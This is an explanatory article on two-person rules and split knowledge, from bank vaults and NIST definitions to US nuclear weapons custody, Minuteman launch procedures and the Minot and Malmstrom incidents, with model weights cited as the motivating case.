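# Two-person rules: from nuclear weapons custody to the NSA after Snowden, and to AI model weights

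## What is a two-person rule, and what is it meant to stop?

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before anyone can access a critical item or carry out a critical act. Banks apply such rules to their vaults, and the US military applies them to nuclear weapons and to the cryptographic keys that protect secret communications. Cloud computing companies offer them for sensitive operations in their customers' systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, turned to the rule in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor working there as a system administrator, copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. Developers of advanced AI now face a similar problem, because an employee who can copy a model's weights alone is in much the same position as Snowden was. The weights are the very long list of numbers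 that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware.

The safe-deposit box is an old and simple example. In a case that ended at the US Supreme Court in 1914, the National Safe Deposit Company described boxes with two keys or two combinations. The renter held one and the company's agents held the other, so opening a box took "the joint act of the customer and the Company". *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, quotes the company's brief. It also quotes a committee of the American Bankers' Association, which complained in 1904 that attendants often took boxes out and put them back "handling both keys", sometimes with the renter out of sight, so that one person could open a box despite its two locks.

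### Forms of the rule

The closest thing to a standard set of definitions is the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gathers them from many government documents. NIST warns readers not to view them as "official" or "preferred".

Several of the definitions require two people to be in the same place. NIST defines *two-person control* as the continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" and familiar with the security requirements. An older wording in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* covers only "positive control material", a military term for the codes and devices that govern the use of nuclear weapons. The same glossary defines *two-person integrity (TPI)*, the rule for cryptographic keys and manuals, as a system of storage and handling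 that prevents anyone from reaching the material alone. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* is an area that, whenever occupied, must contain at least two cleared people who stay within sight of each other. This definition doesn't require them to be able to detect incorrect procedures, so they satisfy it even if one has no idea what the other is doing.

Multi-party authorization is the software form of the two-person rule. One person requests an action, and the system holds the request until another authorized person, who can be in a different city, approves it. Pedersen describes a stricter version designed by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which a second administrator has to repeat the first one's change independently, and the system keeps the change only if the two versions match. The three researchers asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system, without telling them what kind.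 No two users built the same one, so the comparison caught them all. It would not catch two administrators who agreed beforehand on what to type.

An organization can also divide the capability itself so that neither half works alone, which is called *split knowledge*. In the loose sense of NIST's term, separate people each keep part of the data and nobody knows the whole. Suppose a safe has a ten-digit combination and two employees each learn five digits. Neither can open the safe directly, but each has only 100,000 possibilities left to try instead of ten billion. In the strict sense, each person's share reveals nothing about the key, except possibly its length.

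Adi Shamir published a way to achieve this in 1979. Take the case where any two people out of a group should be able to recover a secret number. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, choose its slope at random, and give each person one point on the line. Two points fix the line and therefore the secret. A single point is compatible with every possible crossing, so its holder has learned nothing. To require k people, replace the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1,

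f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the secret, and give person i the value f(i). Any k values determine the polynomial, and k − 1 do not narrow down s at all. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes that last statement exact.) A requirement of this kind, any m people out of n, is a quorum. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, protects a recovery key for the internet's naming system with one. Smartcards carry the shares, and at least five shareholders must take part.

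A split key is vulnerable once the people holding the shares reassemble it, because someone present could copy the complete key. NIST's definition also allows schemes in which each holder performs an operation with their own share, so nobody needs to assemble the key.

How much the second person sees depends on the design. Someone in the room can watch the whole act and interrupt it partway through. An approver sees a request, but may never find out whether the requester then did what it described. Someone who holds one share of a secret may see nothing, because the scheme requires her share but not her judgment.

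NIST uses the term *dual authorization* inconsistently. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) defines it as requiring the "presence and actions" of at least two authorized persons, each able to spot an incorrect procedure. The requirement is weaker in NIST's general catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. In the copy of the catalogue entry at myctrl.tools, *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, two authorized individuals must approve a privileged command, but the text doesn't require them to be present. A company whose two approvers were on different continents could therefore satisfy the catalogue but, on a plain reading, not the 2026 definition.

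### What the rule needs from the two people

Every form of the two-person rule works only if both people are needed. The 1904 attendants broke this condition out of politeness, and organizations break it whenever one employee knows a colleague's password or keeps the spare key.

The second person also has to understand the task well enough to notice a wrong act, which is why the official definitions repeatedly mention detecting incorrect procedures. Airlines faced this problem after March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, flew his aircraft into the French Alps. Canadian and American regulators then required two people in the cockpit at all times. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the stand-in might be a crew member who did not know how to fly and had not necessarily passed the same background checks. Such a person could still help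 by letting the captain back in, but would probably not recognize the early stages of a deliberate descent.

Finally, the second person must be free to refuse. None of the definitions above mentions this condition, and it may be the easiest to lose. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed in October 1999, killing more than two hundred people. As Pedersen recounts it, a recently reprimanded pilot waited until a senior colleague had left the cockpit, ordered a younger first officer out, and put the plane into a dive. The cause of the crash remains in dispute. If the account is right, the cockpit had a competent second person until someone above him ordered him to leave. Casinos try to avoid this problem by drawing the two people from different departments, so that the second person does not report to the cashier's boss and can say no to the cashier. When staff count cash, an employee from an unrelated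 part of the business observes, and often an official of the state gaming commission does too.

### The threats

Most of the threats involve an insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. On a computer system, the insider who matters most is usually a privileged user. NIST defines a *privileged user* as someone authorized, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users cannot. System administrators are the standard example, and their accounts can often read or copy other people's data.

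The most obvious use of a two-person rule is to guard against a lone thief or saboteur. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only administrator of San Francisco's critical network, locked the city out of its systems, including payroll and police records. He held the only credentials and at first refused to hand them over, even in jail. Any form of the rule would have made the lockout harder if it also covered changes to the credentials. If the rule had required a quorum from a larger group, the city could also have recovered access without him. But the rule requires a second qualified administrator, and San Francisco did not have one.

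Catching honest mistakes requires a second person who checks the work. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the US Air Force's aim for nuclear weapons that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This covers mistakes as well as malice. Requiring a second person's presence or approval can catch a mistake if that person understands the work, but splitting a capability between two people does not catch mistakes by itself. For example, the launch keys in an American missile silo are too far apart for one person to turn both, so two people must act, but both could be mistaken.

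A stolen account or access card lets an outsider pass as an insider. At the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City in 2004, an insider stole an employee's card, gave it to a robber, and told the robber when a bag of cash would be in the cashiers' office. One card was enough to get in. If the casino had required two cards or an employee in the room, the robber would have had to steal another credential or face a witness. Remote approval is weaker protection than it looks, because the thief gets approval if the approver sees a familiar name on the screen and clicks. The approver has to check through another channel that the colleague really made the request.

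A two-person rule also guards against coercion, because one person cannot act alone, whether she is stealing or being threatened. Pedersen describes a morning routine that a consultant recommends to credit unions. One employee enters and checks the building while a colleague watches from outside and stays on the phone. A robber hiding inside can threaten the first employee, but she cannot open the vault without her colleague, who calls the police if she does not come out on time.

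Robbers have defeated two-person rules by coercing both keyholders. In November 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards held keys to the vault and each knew part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in, and left with three tons of gold. Another employee had told them which two guards to pick. In December 2004 a gang took hostage relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who both had vault keys. The officials went to work as usual, waited for the other staff to leave and let the gang in, and the bank lost £26.5 million. In both robberies the same criminals could reach both keyholders. Putting two people in the same room does not make this kind of attack much harder, but splitting a secret among people who live far apart, and whose names few colleagues know, does.

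From outside, a coerced pair and a colluding pair can look alike. Police arrested one of the Northern Bank officials on suspicion of conspiracy, and he was found not guilty. A two-person rule can't directly stop collusion, in which two or more insiders knowingly act together, because two willing people satisfy the rule. It seems to guard against collusion only indirectly, since a would-be thief has to find a partner and every colleague he approaches might report him, though Pedersen notes that people often understand two-person control as a measure against collusion. The NIST catalogue suggests rotating the duty so that nobody can count on a particular partner. A larger quorum also raises the number of people a thief has to recruit.

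A bypass is a route to the protected thing that the rule does not cover. The Great Gold Robbery of 1855 is an early example. The South-Eastern Railway carried gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris in safes with two locks each, and kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. According to an account from 1859, though, the company gave three people a set of both keys, in which case any of them could have opened the safes alone. Edward Ager, a career criminal, got a wax impression of the London key from a railway employee, then found the other key in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone and took an impression of it. He used copies to open the safes during the journey. No form of the rule stops a bypass, so the organization has to find the route and close it. In a computer system, a bypass might be a backup copy of the data or an administrator's ability to edit the list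 of approvers. NIST's catalogue accordingly lists dual authorization for system changes and the protection of audit records, as well as for access. An emergency procedure that lets one person act alone is also a bypass, though sometimes a necessary one. The catalogue advises caution with dual authorization where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

### Separation of duties and dual keys

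Separation of duties means that different people do different steps of a process. In the example from NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The catalogue's entry, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. NIST's glossary treats the two-person rule as a type of separation of duties, while the catalogue lists them separately. Banks use "segregation of duties" for both.

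The distinction matters when a single step is enough to do the harm. A payroll clerk can prepare a false check alone, but it is worth nothing until somebody else authorizes it. Copying a file does its harm as soon as the copy is made, so an administrator who can make one alone can do that harm however carefully the organization has divided its other work. A two-person rule requires a second person to take part in the copying itself.

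A dual-key arrangement between two states resembles a two-person rule, but its purpose is to keep either government from using a weapon without the other's consent. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles on the condition that both governments would have to agree to fire them. The keyholders answered to different governments so that either could refuse. Such an arrangement does not determine whether a technician may be alone with the warhead.

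## How did nuclear weapons custody come to need two people, and how does the rule work there?

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States divided control of its nuclear weapons between two organizations. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, an encyclopedia article, President Truman feared that the military might otherwise use them in a crisis without civilian approval. The Air Force had the bombers but had to get the bombs from the Commission. The early bombs also had a removable nuclear core, called a capsule, so the Commission could keep the capsule and let the Air Force store the rest of the bomb. A bomb stolen without its capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion.

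*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Department of Defense, found that officials "rigidly defended" civilian custody at first, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let the Air Force have the capsules for nine bombs. Under President Eisenhower, the armed forces took over most of the stockpile. Until 1951 only the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, had been involved, but smaller tactical weapons then brought in aircraft carriers and overseas commands. SAC also put a growing part of its force on fifteen-minute alert, which meant keeping weapons ready on the aircraft.

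Around 1957, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so a guard or mechanic left alone with one of the new weapons had access to a complete bomb. The civilian custody rule had governed which organization held the weapons, but had never covered what one member of that organization might do.

Fred Iklé studied that problem as an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon, and that "one man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation." He argued that deterrence would not help because it cannot dissuade a madman. He recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the weapons have coded locks. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon.

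Custody was a particular worry at allied bases, where pilots from other NATO countries stood ready to fly with American bombs. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the bombs until the president released them. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons for Congress, toured some of these bases. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, later described allied fighters on alert with American bombs under them, guarded by a single young American sentry with a rifle. That sentry was the American half of the dual-key arrangement on that runway, so a pilot who decided to take off only had to get past him or persuade him.

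Doubts about these aircraft continued under President Kennedy. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprinted history, describes committee members who questioned plans to enlarge the force on quick-reaction alert. They supported Kennedy's decision to keep the more powerful two-stage thermonuclear weapons off the allied fighter-bombers. They also recommended pulling back weapons near the front line because they thought these were vulnerable to a sudden attack.

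### When the rule began

An Air Force script dates the "two-man rule" to 1962, but the encyclopedia article dates it to the late 1950s and describes it as a requirement that two people act simultaneously to fire any nuclear weapon. Iklé's recollection fits the earlier date. He remembered recommending a second person in the study that RAND had him present, and his memorandum is dated October 15, 1958. But the summary in The President and the Bomb's *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* mentions only locks on the weapons and sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without authorization. In these accounts, the only evidence that he recommended a second person is his own memory.

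Official standards also predate 1962. According to the Department of Defense's 2024 press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the department's four standards for nuclear surety (the military's word for safety, security and control together) had not changed substantively since 1960. The standards call for measures to prevent deliberate unauthorized arming or launching. Requiring two people is an obvious way to do this, but the standards do not specify a number of people, so they are only indirect evidence of a two-person rule.

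Veterans remember the rule's wording better than its date. In *James F. Bond Sr. Interview, 26 February 2005* (2005), Bond recited from memory the Strategic Air Command's "two man policy", which required at least two authorized people, "each capable of detecting incorrect procedures" in the task, to be present whenever a weapon or nuclear component was out of secure storage. His wording is very close to the modern text.

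The evidence suggests the rule began before 1962, probably between 1958 and 1960. Some commands may have adopted it before the Air Force made it uniform in 1962, or people may have later confused it with the coded locks, which do date from that year. A dated directive from SAC or the Air Force would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

A popular story traces the rule to Kennedy's visit to an Army base in West Germany in 1963. *It Takes Two People to Launch a Nuclear Weapon. With One Exception* (2022) calls the story "likely apocryphal". Its writer, who served on a two-person control team in West Germany, heard it from a lieutenant colonel. All the dates given above are earlier than the visit, so if any of them is correct, the rule did not originate there. Similar stories about Kennedy remain unproven unless somebody finds a record from the time.

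### Coded locks

In June 1962 Kennedy directed the government to install *permissive action links* (PALs) on the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A PAL is a coded switch inside a weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The encyclopedia article says that most nuclear weapons received PALs in 1962, but this seems too early, because the order covered the NATO weapons and the strategic forces got comparable controls later.

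To unlock one of the early versions, two custodians attached a cable from a portable decoder to the weapon. They turned knobs on the decoder to enter a four-digit code, and each custodian knew only two of the digits. Small gears and cams inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to release the switch.

This is split knowledge in the loose sense, and a custodian who knew two digits of the four-digit code had only 100 combinations left to try. He could try them all in fifty minutes if he had to wait thirty seconds after each attempt, or in a little over four hours if he had to wait two and a half minutes. Dividing the code in half is therefore good protection only if someone will interrupt him before he finishes, or if the lock limits the number of attempts, as later PALs do.

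All the armed services opposed the locks at first, as did the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the generals in charge of SAC and of NATO's forces. A lock gives a weapon one more way to fail in war, and a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters may never receive the code. But a PAL keeps working after a guard has been overpowered or has changed sides, because it is built into the weapon. It would have helped with the lone sentry on the runway, since the pilot could have taken off with the bomb but could not have armed it without the code. A PAL does not prevent theft or stop a technician from damaging the weapon or wiring something incorrectly, so the military still needs people to watch for those.

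### The two-person concept

The U.S. Air Force calls its rule for those people the *two-person concept*. For many years, the main text was Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993), which replaced an older regulation. The Air Force has since moved the rule to chapter 5 of Instruction 91-101, published in 2020 and amended in 2022.

The rule's stated aim has become more modest. In 1993 it was still to "make sure" that nobody could commit an incorrect or unauthorized act alone, and now it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The new wording is more accurate, because two people cannot guarantee that no such act will happen. It also matches the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that now governs all the services, which defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility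 of an event, without implying "absolute assurance".

A team needs at least two people whom the commander has authorized and whose qualifications a supervisor has verified. Each member must

- hold a current certification of personal reliability,
- know the surety requirements of the task,
- be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure,
- have completed nuclear surety training, and
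- have been designated for that task.

An unqualified person can enter to do a specific job only if a two-person team escorts them. The escorts must understand the task well enough to recognize a wrong step.

Some technically qualified people are barred from serving on a two-person team. The Department of Defense excludes anyone with access to what the Department of Energy calls Sigma 14 information, which describes how someone might deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, including ways around the safeguards. The Air Force also excludes people whose records carry an assignment code connected with its studies of unauthorized launch. Neither has published an explanation, but a likely reason is that these people know attacks that an ordinary partner would not recognize. If so, the military accepts that training cannot prepare the second person to recognize every attack,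 and it keeps people with the most dangerous knowledge away from the weapons.

Foreign nationals can join a team at an allied base if their own government screens them under an equivalent program. When a host-nation pilot is the only person vouching for entry to the area, an American custodian must also be there until someone gives an authorized release. There may still be only one American, as with the lone sentry, but the arrangement is now more formal.

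### No-lone zones and locked rooms

A unit marks out no-lone zones around the weapons and critical components. It posts signs at the internal entrances, and the Air Force forbids outside signs that would reveal where the weapons are. The guard who controls entry cannot count as the second person for someone inside, because a technician could then be alone with a weapon while the guard was at the door.

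One member of the pair may go briefly out of sight if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. A violation occurs when a lone individual in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage the weapon, so a momentary breach that gave nobody that opportunity does not count. By 2013 the U.S. Air Force had added a provision that one person in a team of more than two may be out of sight in a place from which he cannot affect the weapon, and the current text gives a lavatory inside the zone as an example. These exceptions make the rule workable, but they require the team to judge correctly what someone could have done while nobody was looking.

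Team members must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop an incorrect or unauthorized act, and must report deviations to a supervisor. The duty applies regardless of rank, so a junior technician is supposed to intervene if a senior one skips a step, though whether he actually would depends on the unit. The Air Force also tells units not to let people wear gas masks while handling real nuclear weapons during exercises, partly so that they can recognize one another.

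Because two people cannot always be present with every component, the Air Force allows substitutes. A unit can store critical components in an approved vault or container within a no-lone zone. Every entrance must have either two padlocks, with no one able to open both, or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors must report to an alarm station that is always staffed. Alternatively, a unit can fit an approved tamper indicator, which shows afterward if someone has got inside the component but does not keep a lone person out.

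The exception for maintenance at a missile launch control center combines both methods. After a team has removed all the critical components, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone if it has two combination locks. If the watcher knows one combination, the maintenance team holds the other and puts a numbered seal on the door. The team checks the seal's number with someone at another site when it seals the door and again when it breaks the seal. It receives its seals daily and may not store unused ones at the site, because anyone with a spare could break a seal, go in and replace it. If the watcher knows neither combination, the maintenance team splits the two among its members.

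Units may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply "even during war", and an emergency never permits units to give up American custody of a nuclear weapon, or to use one, without a valid order.

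Everyone who detects a violation has to report it, and the Air Force handles the report through its mishap system. A broken seal leads to an investigation unless someone broke it accidentally during authorized work. Meanwhile the unit keeps control of the system, checks its integrity, and reseals it only if it is sure that nothing is wrong. The rule is stricter for critical components that a unit has stored improperly, which lose their certification for use if the investigation cannot positively rule out tampering. Even an innocent lapse can therefore take equipment out of service. This gives units a strong reason to follow the rule, but probably also a reason not to report a violation that nobody else saw.

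### Screening the two people

A pair gives little protection if both members are dangerous or impaired. The military therefore screens both members through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which is now part of a broader set of rules called personnel reliability assurance. The commander or another certifying official interviews each candidate and reviews their background investigation, service record and medical record. Jobs that combine access to weapons with technical knowledge of them require a deeper background investigation than jobs with access alone.

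Screening continues after certification. The Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation of people in nuclear operations, and the Air Force makes its clinics responsible for the program's medical and dental requirements. A supervisor might report a member's heavy drinking, or a doctor might report a new prescription that causes drowsiness. Members must also report their own problems. The certifying official can temporarily suspend someone from nuclear duties, or decertify them if the problem is serious enough.

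The system also relies on colleagues to report changes in one another's behavior. *Thrawn Rickle 33*, an essay on a personal website, gives the example of a lieutenant who suddenly starts drinking three cups of coffee each morning instead of one. The seaman who brings the coffee must report the change, and if he doesn't and it later matters, he can be punished as severely as the lieutenant. The essay also claims that two people who share control of launch materials may not form close personal ties. It cites no regulation, so the details are uncertain, but such a ban would make sense because friends may find it harder to report one another and easier to conspire.

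Screening and the two-person concept are meant to cover each other's failures. If the reliability program misses someone who hides an illness or changes suddenly, a competent partner may still stop that person. Two members with interim certification, whose full screening is not complete, cannot form a team, so at least one member of any pair has passed the full screening. The program's main weakness is that it depends on honest reports. Someone who expects to lose their job for seeing a psychiatrist may not go, and then nobody learns about the problem.

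### Launching a Minuteman

Films have made two officers turning keys the most familiar image of two-person control, as Pedersen notes. In a real launch of a Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, the keys come near the end. A squadron has fifty missiles in separate silos and five underground launch control centers, each with two officers on duty. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

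1. A coded order arrives, and both officers decode it.
2. They open a safe that has two locks. Each officer can open only one of them, so neither can reach the contents alone. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which carry codes for checking that an order is genuine.
3. They compare the code in the order with the authenticator. Both must be satisfied that the order is valid before either starts a command to enable or launch missiles.
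4. They enter the unlock code that came with the order, which enables the missiles.
5. They turn their launch switches together, since one person cannot reach them all.
6. The system counts this as one vote. When a crew in a second launch control center casts another, the missiles launch.

The second vote raises the number of people needed for an immediate launch to four. A single vote starts a timer, and if no one intervenes before it runs out, the missiles can launch on that vote alone. The Air Force sets the timer to at least thirty minutes so that other crews can notice the command and inhibit it. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start to inhibit it immediately. The designers did not require the second vote in all cases because a Soviet attack might have left only one center working.

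Two officers who conspired to launch a missile would need the unlock code, which higher authorities hold. They would then need either another crew to join them or all the other crews to do nothing. Because this arrangement depends on the other centers being able to intervene, the Air Force requires at least two centers to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit it. If one center could launch a missile and no other could stop it, a team has to go to the silo and lock the missile's safety switch by hand.

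When only one center is left to control a squadron's missiles, its crew normally has a control panel that can inhibit a launch but cannot order one. The Air Force keeps working launch panels elsewhere and can bring one in at high readiness. When it does, it also adds a second crew to replace the missing second center. Both crews, four people in total, must then authenticate an order.

The rule for handling launch codes goes further than a two-person rule. No individual, courier team or installation team may hold a combination of codes or devices that reveals everything necessary to enable or launch a weapon, so two couriers who colluded would still lack part of what they needed. Anyone who has seen the current code values needs an escort to enter a launch control center or a silo that contains operational codes.

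Maintenance crews' work gets a similar independent check before simulated launch tests. A two-person team inspects the silo to make sure the first-stage ignition cable is disconnected and the safety pins are in place. Neither inspector can come from the team that prepared the silo, so four people look at the work and the last two are not checking their own.

Even so, one of the two officers in a launch control center may sleep on duty, because the locks, seals and other centers still restrict the officer who is awake. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the authenticator container is unlocked with authenticators in it, someone may have compromised the codes, the blast door is not secure, or a visitor is present. The visitor rule has an exception for a few senior commanders, but only if they visit alone. Because they could overrule the crew, they must not know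 how to bypass the system, so the exception excludes anyone who knows the current unlock codes or has ever had access to studies of unauthorized launch.

### Submarines and single-seat aircraft

More crew members take part in a launch on a missile submarine, which has no second launch center to cast a vote or inhibit the launch. Officers decode and authenticate the order in pairs, and the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, must both agree that it is valid. The captain needs a key to permit the launch, and the weapons officer controls a separate firing trigger.

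For much of the Cold War, a submarine's crew could physically have launched its missiles without receiving a code from outside. The Navy changed this in the late 1990s. The captain's key is now in a safe whose combination nobody on board knows, and the combination arrives with the launch order. Requiring more crew members to take part would not provide the same protection, because even a conspiracy of the whole crew would lack the combination. However, the submarine cannot launch its missiles until it receives the message, and receiving it may be difficult in a war.

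A single-seat fighter has no room for a second person, and the safety rules allow specific exceptions for such cases. The Air Force requires the pilot of a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons to have full rather than interim certification. Two people can control the bomb on the ground, but after takeoff the protection comes from the pilot's reliability, the lock in the weapon and the secrecy of the code.

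### The president's order

None of these requirements applies to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense instruction describes the president as the "sole authority" for their use, and defines deliberate unauthorized use to include a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized. The two officers are therefore not there to prevent a launch that the president has genuinely ordered. Their procedure requires them to check that the order is authentic, but does not require them to judge whether it is wise.

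To order a launch, the president identifies himself to military officers using a code that he or an aide carries, and the officers send the order to the forces. Advisers may take part in a conference beforehand, but the procedure does not require their agreement. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that no other official has a formal veto over the policy decision, and contrasts this with a system in which a committee holds the authority, such as the Soviet Politburo, or one with a two-man rule. Officers could refuse an order they believed to be illegal, but that would be disobedience, not a formal veto.

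The main argument for this arrangement is speed. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. A second official might be dead or unreachable. The argument is much weaker for a U.S. first strike, because the president would usually have time to consult someone. Members of Congress and outside scholars have proposed requiring another official's consent in some circumstances, but the Department of Defense left the president's sole authority unchanged in its 2024 instruction.

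Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, ran into this limit in 1973 while training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that his conscience required him to know. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the Air Force in 1975 after his appeals failed.

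## What does the nuclear record show the rule prevents?

No unauthorized launch or detonation of an American nuclear weapon is publicly known. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the military's Cold War accidents and near misses, thought this was a better result than anyone had a right to expect. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage from his book in which he adds that the military's record was worse than the public knew.

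It is hard to tell how much the two-person rule contributed to this record. Coded locks, armed guards, personnel screening and the secrecy of the launch codes were all in use over the same decades, so nobody can separate the rule's effect from theirs. There was also no known unauthorized detonation between 1945 and the late 1950s, before the rule began, although the country had far fewer weapons then and a civilian agency held many of them. The rule may also have worked mainly by discouraging people, and there would be no record of an airman who decided not to tamper with a bomb because he would never be alone with it.

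The lack of any unauthorized detonation since 1960 is fairly weak evidence even about the whole system. If the annual chance of one were a constant p, the chance of going 65 years without one would be (1 − p)⁶⁵, which is 5% when p is about 4.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only an annual risk above roughly one in 22. The true risk is probably far lower, but we infer that from what we know about the locks and procedures, not from the record.

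The documented failures are more informative because investigators could find out what the people involved had done. The rule works only if the second person is present, pays attention, understands the task, and judges it independently of the first.

### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, and nobody on board knew. The plan was to move twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, traces the mistake to a late change. Minot's maintenance squadron swapped one pylon for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiration dates. It updated the movement plan but not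 the internal documents that crews worked from every day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared that pylon for the flight.

Four groups should have caught this: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the missiles out, the aircraft's crew chief, and the aircrew. The missiles look the same from outside whatever they carry, so each group had to check the payload, and none checked it properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to hold the inert missiles. The warheads then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until that base's convoy crew followed the procedure and found them.

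The four checks at Minot were not independent. Everyone believed that the missiles were inert, so they had little reason to look hard. If each check would miss a warhead one time in a hundred, all four would miss it one time in 100 million, but only if they were independent. The crews had also started to overlap their work to save time. The first check should take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else happens in the building, but the convoy crew was hooking up its trailer while that check was still going on, in effect assuming that the first crew would find nothing wrong.

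Some crews lacked competence as well as independence. The checklists for the storage crew and the aircrew told them to "verify which payload is installed", but the Board found that some crews did not think this required a physical check. Minot had once marked inert missiles with placards and orange cones, but by then it used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring the groups that handled bomber weapons to check serial numbers and sign a formal document whenever custody changed, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Board recommended requiring signatures again.

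A unit can only keep a no-lone zone around a weapon that it knows is there. Plenty of people were around the missiles, but once the warheads had left storage as ordinary cargo, those people had no reason to insist on two qualified team members. A mechanic could probably have worked alone beside six warheads without breaking any rule that he thought applied. The paperwork error had created an unintended way around the rule, and an insider with control over the work documents might be able to create one deliberately.

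### The sleeping crew, 2008

On July 12, 2008, three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot fell asleep in the crew's above-ground rest area while they were responsible for classified launch code devices. CBS News' *Air Force Crew Dozes Off With Launch Codes* reports that military and NSA experts investigated, and that an Air Force spokesman called the incident "just a procedural violation". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, according to the Air Force, newer codes had already replaced the ones in the room, the containers stayed locked, only the crew knew the combinations, and security forces controlled access to the site.

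The rule failed in this case because, for a while, nobody was watching. Three authorized people were in the right place, one more than the rule usually requires. The third person made no difference, perhaps because all three were tired for the same reason.

The locks and guards would still have stopped an outsider, but they might not have stopped a crew member who woke up before the others. If he knew every combination, he could have opened the containers unobserved, although he would have found only expired codes. He could not have opened them alone if the crew had divided the combinations, as officers do with the safe in a launch control center.

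The Air Force decertified all three, reprimanded them and took part of their pay for two months. It also sanctioned six more officers, including two squadron commanders, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Such penalties encourage crews to stay awake, but they also give a crew that wakes up to find everything in order a reason not to report that it fell asleep, so there have probably been more cases than are known.

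### The Malmstrom tests, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The cheating did not violate the two-person rule, because nobody was improperly alone with a weapon or a code. But the tests were one way the Air Force checked that both members of a launch crew knew their job, and the cheating weakened the expectation that each would report the other.

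Air Force investigators found the material by chance while searching officers' phones in a drug case. As the Defense Department (2014) explained in a briefing that March, four officers were at the center of the ring, and the phones held signs of cheating from as early as November 2011. One message included a photograph of a classified test answer. The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers. A review of 88 cases substantiated 79 of them, and Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

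| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

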